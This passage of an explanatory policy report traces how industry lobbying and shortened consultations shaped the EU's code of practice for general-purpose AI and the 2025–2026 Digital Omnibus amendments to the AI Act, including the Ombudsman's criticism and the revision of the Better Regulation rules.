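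The best evidence that companies changed the code concerns discrimination. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five dangers that signatories had to treat as systemic risks. One was "large-scale, illegal discrimination", for example when many employers or public bodies use the same biased model to make decisions about people. The others were cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human oversight. A second list contained risks that signatories only had to consider.

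Google and Microsoft then used identical wording in their lobby papers to ask for discrimination to be moved to the optional list. The third draft made that change, so companies had to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's most advanced capabilities.

The change closely matched the earlier request, but the drafters may have had other reasons for it. One possible reason is that the Act ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities, while even a fairly simple model can discriminate. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) responds to two further explanations. One was that risks to fundamental rights arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models. The other was that the code should be easy to comply with and should follow safety frameworks that many companies already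 used.

The letter's signatories answered that the Act requires developers to address all systemic risks, and that Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. The second explanation partly supports CEO's case, because if drafters start from companies' existing practice, those companies shape the code whether or not they lobby.

The drafters also softened the copyright chapter. The second draft required signatories to check datasets they obtained from others, but the third required them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets. Google and Microsoft had objected to the stricter version. But not all developers wanted weaker rules. Hugging Face, which had a place in the provider workshops, criticised the third draft in its *EU AI Act* comments for no longer requiring developers to tell their business customers what their training data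 contained.

### The final months

The process became less open after March 2025. According to Torchio and Goodger, working group experts described a marked loss of transparency from around the time of the third draft. In June, Paul Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in an opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that leading US companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, but the two did not say how they knew this. The US government was also pressing the Commission to drop the code.

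The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It no longer had two lists, and signatories had to analyse whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, were systemic. Torchio and Goodger welcomed this but wanted a future version to name discrimination. The drafters removed protections for whistleblowers. Although Microsoft had asked governments in 2023 to strike independent experts from the Act, the drafters kept outside evaluation of the riskiest models in the code, with an exemption for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

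Torchio and Goodger judged that the Commission had managed the drafting skilfully "for the most part", despite the concessions to industry and although the process became less open towards the end. By September 2025, most Western developers of general-purpose models had publicly backed the code or said they would sign it. Meta was the only one of the largest companies to refuse.

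## The Digital Omnibus and the revision of the consultation rules, 2025 to 2026

On 19 November 2025, four months after publishing the code of practice, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package amending EU laws on data protection, cybersecurity and AI. The Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied, but most of those for high-risk systems did not.

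### What the omnibus changed in the AI Act

The European Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that the high-risk duties could not start smoothly on time. Member states were late in appointing authorities to enforce the Act and bodies to certify systems. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were also missing.

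The Commission wanted the duties to start only when standards or other support tools were available, with a final date in case they never arrived. For listed uses such as hiring, that date was December 2027, according to *Omnibus Feedback Closes*, a newsletter report from EU Deregulation Alert. The original date was August 2026, so these duties could start up to 16 months late. For AI built into regulated products, the final date was August 2028.

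The proposal contained several other changes:

- A company whose system falls in a high-risk area, but which concludes that the system itself is not high-risk, would no longer have to enter it in a public EU database.
- Developers and users of any AI system or model could process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias.
- The Commission's AI Office would supervise many of the systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.
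- Companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized would get some of the same relief from paperwork.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's two lead committees adopted their report five days later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, just over seven months after the proposal, compared with three years for the original Act.

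Parliament and Council kept a delay for high-risk systems but made changes of their own. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes several of them. The two institutions banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, from December 2026. They cut the extra time that companies would get to mark AI-generated content from six months to three. They also left national authorities in charge of some systems that the AI Office would otherwise have supervised, including those used by police, border authorities, courts and financial institutions. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can set requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery rules instead.

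### Four weeks for comments and no impact assessment

The Commission opened a call for evidence on the whole package on 16 September 2025 and closed it on 14 October. Four weeks is the normal length for a call for evidence, but the Commission did not follow it with the usual 12-week questionnaire. It published the finished proposal five weeks after the call closed.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) points to three questionnaires from spring 2025 that included questions on simplification. They covered the EU's AI and data strategies and the revision of a cybersecurity law, and drew 718 responses in total. But none ran for 12 weeks, and respondents answered before the Commission had set out the scope of the omnibus.

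The call for evidence drew 512 responses. Business sent 63% of them (35.9% from business associations and 27.2% from companies), almost five times the 13.2% sent by NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations. Citizens sent just under 10%. Excluding citizens, the business share was 70%, compared with 43.5% in the White Paper consultation and about half in late 2024.

That is the strongest skew in any of the AI-related consultations so far, although the comparison is imperfect because the 2025 call also covered cybersecurity and data protection, and much of the feedback was about cookie banners. Two-thirds of the companies that replied were small or medium-sized, so large companies writing in their own name sent only about 9% of all responses. But large companies also belong to many of the associations, and a quarter of all responses came from Belgium, where most EU-level associations have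 their offices.

Between 15 September and 6 October 2025, officials also held five "reality checks", which are invited discussions about how rules work in practice. The Commission's staff document describes them as focus groups with businesses and representatives of civil society. But EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, objected in its *Consultation response to the European Commission's call for evidence* that the reality checks had "focused almost exclusively on industry voices" and that consultation periods were extraordinarily short. The disagreement over who was represented is hard to settle without the lists of participants, which is a reason to publish them.

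A separate survey of small firms received 106 responses, about a third of them from Greece. Officials also held what the Commission called a large number of individual meetings with interested parties during 2025.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It argued that the amendments were technical, that legislators had already agreed the underlying rules, and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, whose negative opinion had forced officials to rewrite their first assessment of the AI Act, therefore had no assessment to review. Officials instead published the staff document, which sets out their reasoning and respondents' views. They estimated that the AI changes would save between €297 million and €433 million.

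The Commission had reason to hurry. The duties for high-risk AI systems were set to begin in August 2026, and a full 12-week consultation and an impact assessment might have made the proposal too late to delay them. National leaders had also asked in October 2025 for more simplification packages, including one on digital rules, as part of a wider effort to make the EU economy more competitive.

The claim that there were no options to compare is much weaker. The Commission could have chosen a fixed date, a shorter delay or a delay for small firms only, and it could have simplified the database entry instead of removing it. Parliament and Council did choose an alternative when they cut the period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three.

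### Matching the proposal to lobby papers

Two months after the proposal, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared eight changes across the whole package with papers from technology companies and their associations. Seven closely followed the positions of large technology companies, according to *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), a sympathetic summary by The Good Lobby, another campaign group. The eighth would loosen the limits on automated decisions about people, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl thought that lobbying by insurers had mattered most in that case.

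Three of the eight changes concern the AI Act: the database, sensitive data and the delay. The Commission's proposal on the database very closely matches a request from Dot Europe, a trade association whose members include large technology companies. Dot Europe had asked that a provider able to justify treating its system as low-risk "should not be required to register". DigitalEurope, a larger technology association, had wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether.

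Google had asked for permission to use sensitive data against bias in "all AI systems and general purpose AI models". The Commission's proposal covered all systems and models, but it allowed this use only for detecting and correcting bias, and attached safeguards. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe the change as letting companies use sensitive data to train AI, which makes it sound broader than it was.

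These are matches with the Commission's draft, not with the law that Parliament and Council adopted.

The delay is a good test of the method because many groups had a stake in it. In its response to the call for evidence, DigitalEurope asked for the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the relevant standards were published. CCIA wanted a similar wait for the Act in general, counted from when guidance, codes or standards were published. Meta wanted to "first pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act while legislators reformed it.

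The Commission's proposal followed DigitalEurope's basic idea of tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. But it gave companies less than DigitalEurope had requested, because it also set a final date after which the duties would apply even if the standards were still missing. The adopted law moved further from what CCIA and Meta wanted. Parliament and Council delayed the high-risk duties without pausing the Act as a whole, allowed only three extra months, until 2 December 2026, for marking AI-generated content, and added a new ban.

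Like companies, governments that had not yet appointed their enforcement authorities had reason to want a delay, and the shortage of standards was a practical problem regardless of who raised it. But most of the NGOs that answered the call for evidence urged the Commission not to weaken existing protections, and many associations of small firms wanted to keep the essential rules that let them compete on equal terms. The delay suited large technology companies, but the Commission could well have proposed it without their lobbying.

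Industry influence is a more plausible explanation for the registration exemption. The lack of standards does not explain why companies should no longer have to list these systems in a database, and Dot Europe had asked for nearly the same exemption. The Commission said the systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks, so registering them was an unnecessary burden. Internal drafts could show whether officials had reached that view before they read Dot Europe's paper.

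The companies have said little publicly about the analysis. The Business and Human Rights Centre, an NGO that asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited replies from three companies and five associations named in it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Dot Europe did not respond, and CCIA declined to comment. The centre also lists several associations, including DigitalEurope, that rejected a later Corporate Europe Observatory report, but that report concerned a separate law, the planned Digital Fairness Act. The companies' silence does not mean they accept the criticism, and they had already defended the substance of their requests in their consultation responses. Google, for example, argued that wider use of sensitive data would help developers build fairer AI.

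### Lobbying budgets and meetings

The digital industry's lobbying spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The figures come from a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based on the EU's transparency register. They cover all EU policy and do not separate out spending on the AI Act, but they show that the industry can afford to follow a law from the first notice to the final vote, which few NGOs can do on several laws at once.

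Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that Meta had met members of three right-wing and far-right groups in Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the previous term. They present this as a change of strategy. It may be, but all members and their assistants must now report their meetings, so some of the increase could come from better records.

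### The Ombudsman's finding on urgent proposals

On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how it had prepared three earlier sets of proposals. Civil society organisations had complained that the Commission skipped impact assessments and public consultations because it considered the proposals urgent. The cases concerned:

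- Omnibus I, which cut back EU rules on corporate sustainability
- two proposals against migrant smuggling
- changes to the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of farm support.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, did not examine the Digital Omnibus. The Commission also gave a different main reason for skipping the impact assessment on that proposal, saying the changes were technical. The cases she did examine are still relevant because they concern the same practice of amending laws quickly, with less evidence and consultation than the rules normally require.

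The Better Regulation rules allow exemptions for urgent proposals but do not define urgency. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), the Commission had based its claims of urgency on its leaders' changing priorities in one case, geopolitical trends in another and farmers' protests in a third. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, objected that such a broad reading would let the Commission's leadership declare almost anything urgent.

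She also found that the Commission had kept poor records of who requested and approved the exemptions, and had published its supporting analysis late. In the sustainability and farming cases, it had failed to seek a broad and balanced range of views. For Omnibus I, the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft, when even the fast-track procedure normally allows 48 hours.

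Anjinho recommended that the Commission define urgency, record and explain each exemption, and set a procedure for consulting on urgent proposals. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had objective reasons to act quickly in all three cases, but it agreed to keep better records and to consider clearer criteria when it revised the rules.

### The revision of the Better Regulation rules

On 28 April 2026, the European Commission set out its plan to revise the consultation rules in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*. It argued that it needed to respond faster to economic and geopolitical pressure, and said people had complained about long, overlapping and repetitive consultations. It wants to consult the public only once on each initiative, through either a call for evidence or a questionnaire. The plan would let it shorten the standard 12-week period for a questionnaire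 by up to six weeks if it also consulted in other ways.

Some of the changes would add scrutiny. The Commission says it will be able to prepare more impact assessments because each will be shorter and limited to a proposal's main effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board would also review a wider range of proposals. For "targeted" changes that leave a law's objectives largely intact, it would make recommendations instead of giving a positive or negative opinion.

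The Commission would probably have put the Digital Omnibus in that category, because it described the amendments as technical. Under the new approach, the Board might at least have commented on the proposal, but could not have sent it back with a negative opinion.

For urgent proposals, the Commission would normally still issue a call for evidence. In exceptional cases, the commissioner responsible for better regulation could waive the call for evidence as well, provided the Commission recorded and published the reasons. The criteria for urgency include external shocks, legal deadlines and the consequences of waiting, but also a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

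Anjinho considered this last criterion too vague and feared that urgent procedures could become the usual way to make EU law. She also doubted that a call for evidence was enough, because people answer it before they can see the Commission's preferred options. That criticism also applies to the Digital Omnibus, because respondents had little detail to go on in September 2025 and could comment on the actual amendments only after the Commission had adopted its proposal.

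Kergueno and colleagues at Transparency International EU also objected in October 2026 that a single commissioner should not have the discretion to grant exemptions from consultation. The organisations that had complained to the Ombudsman pointed out that the same commissioner might also be in charge of the proposal that needs the exemption, and that the rules name nobody else to decide.

The second objection is that the revision does not require targeted consultations, such as reality checks, to be balanced or transparent, or their participants to join the EU's lobby register. The Commission says it will seek "diverse views" and a varied set of participants, but this is a statement of intent, and officials could meet it by inviting a token NGO to a meeting of companies.

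The evidence for these objections comes from Omnibus I, the sustainability package, and does not directly concern the AI Act. On 6 February 2025 the Commission held a closed roundtable on that package instead of a public consultation. Of the 110 organisations on its list, at least two-thirds represented business, 13 described themselves as NGOs, and 12 were not in the lobby register. Transparency International EU obtained the list only after a formal appeal, 17 months after the meeting.

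ExxonMobil met Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner leading the simplification work, the day before the roundtable. The company later claimed that the due diligence directive had been "modified because of our advocacy". This claim is more direct evidence of influence than a similarity between texts, though a company may exaggerate its own success.

The Digital Omnibus was more open than this, because anyone could answer the call for evidence. Both used invited discussions to gather evidence that an impact assessment and a full public consultation would normally supply. Unless the revised rules require officials to publish who attended, outsiders will struggle to check whether the participants were balanced.

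The European Economic and Social Committee is an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups. At a debate with Dombrovskis in September 2026, it supported simpler rules but asked for stronger evidence, clearer safeguards and more democratic scrutiny, according to its *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026).

The April plan took effect at once, but the Commission is applying it gradually. According to Kergueno and colleagues, the Commission had not finished writing it into the guidelines and toolbox by October 2026. Anjinho closed her three cases in June without further inquiries, and said she would judge the new rules once the Commission had adopted them and used them on actual proposals.
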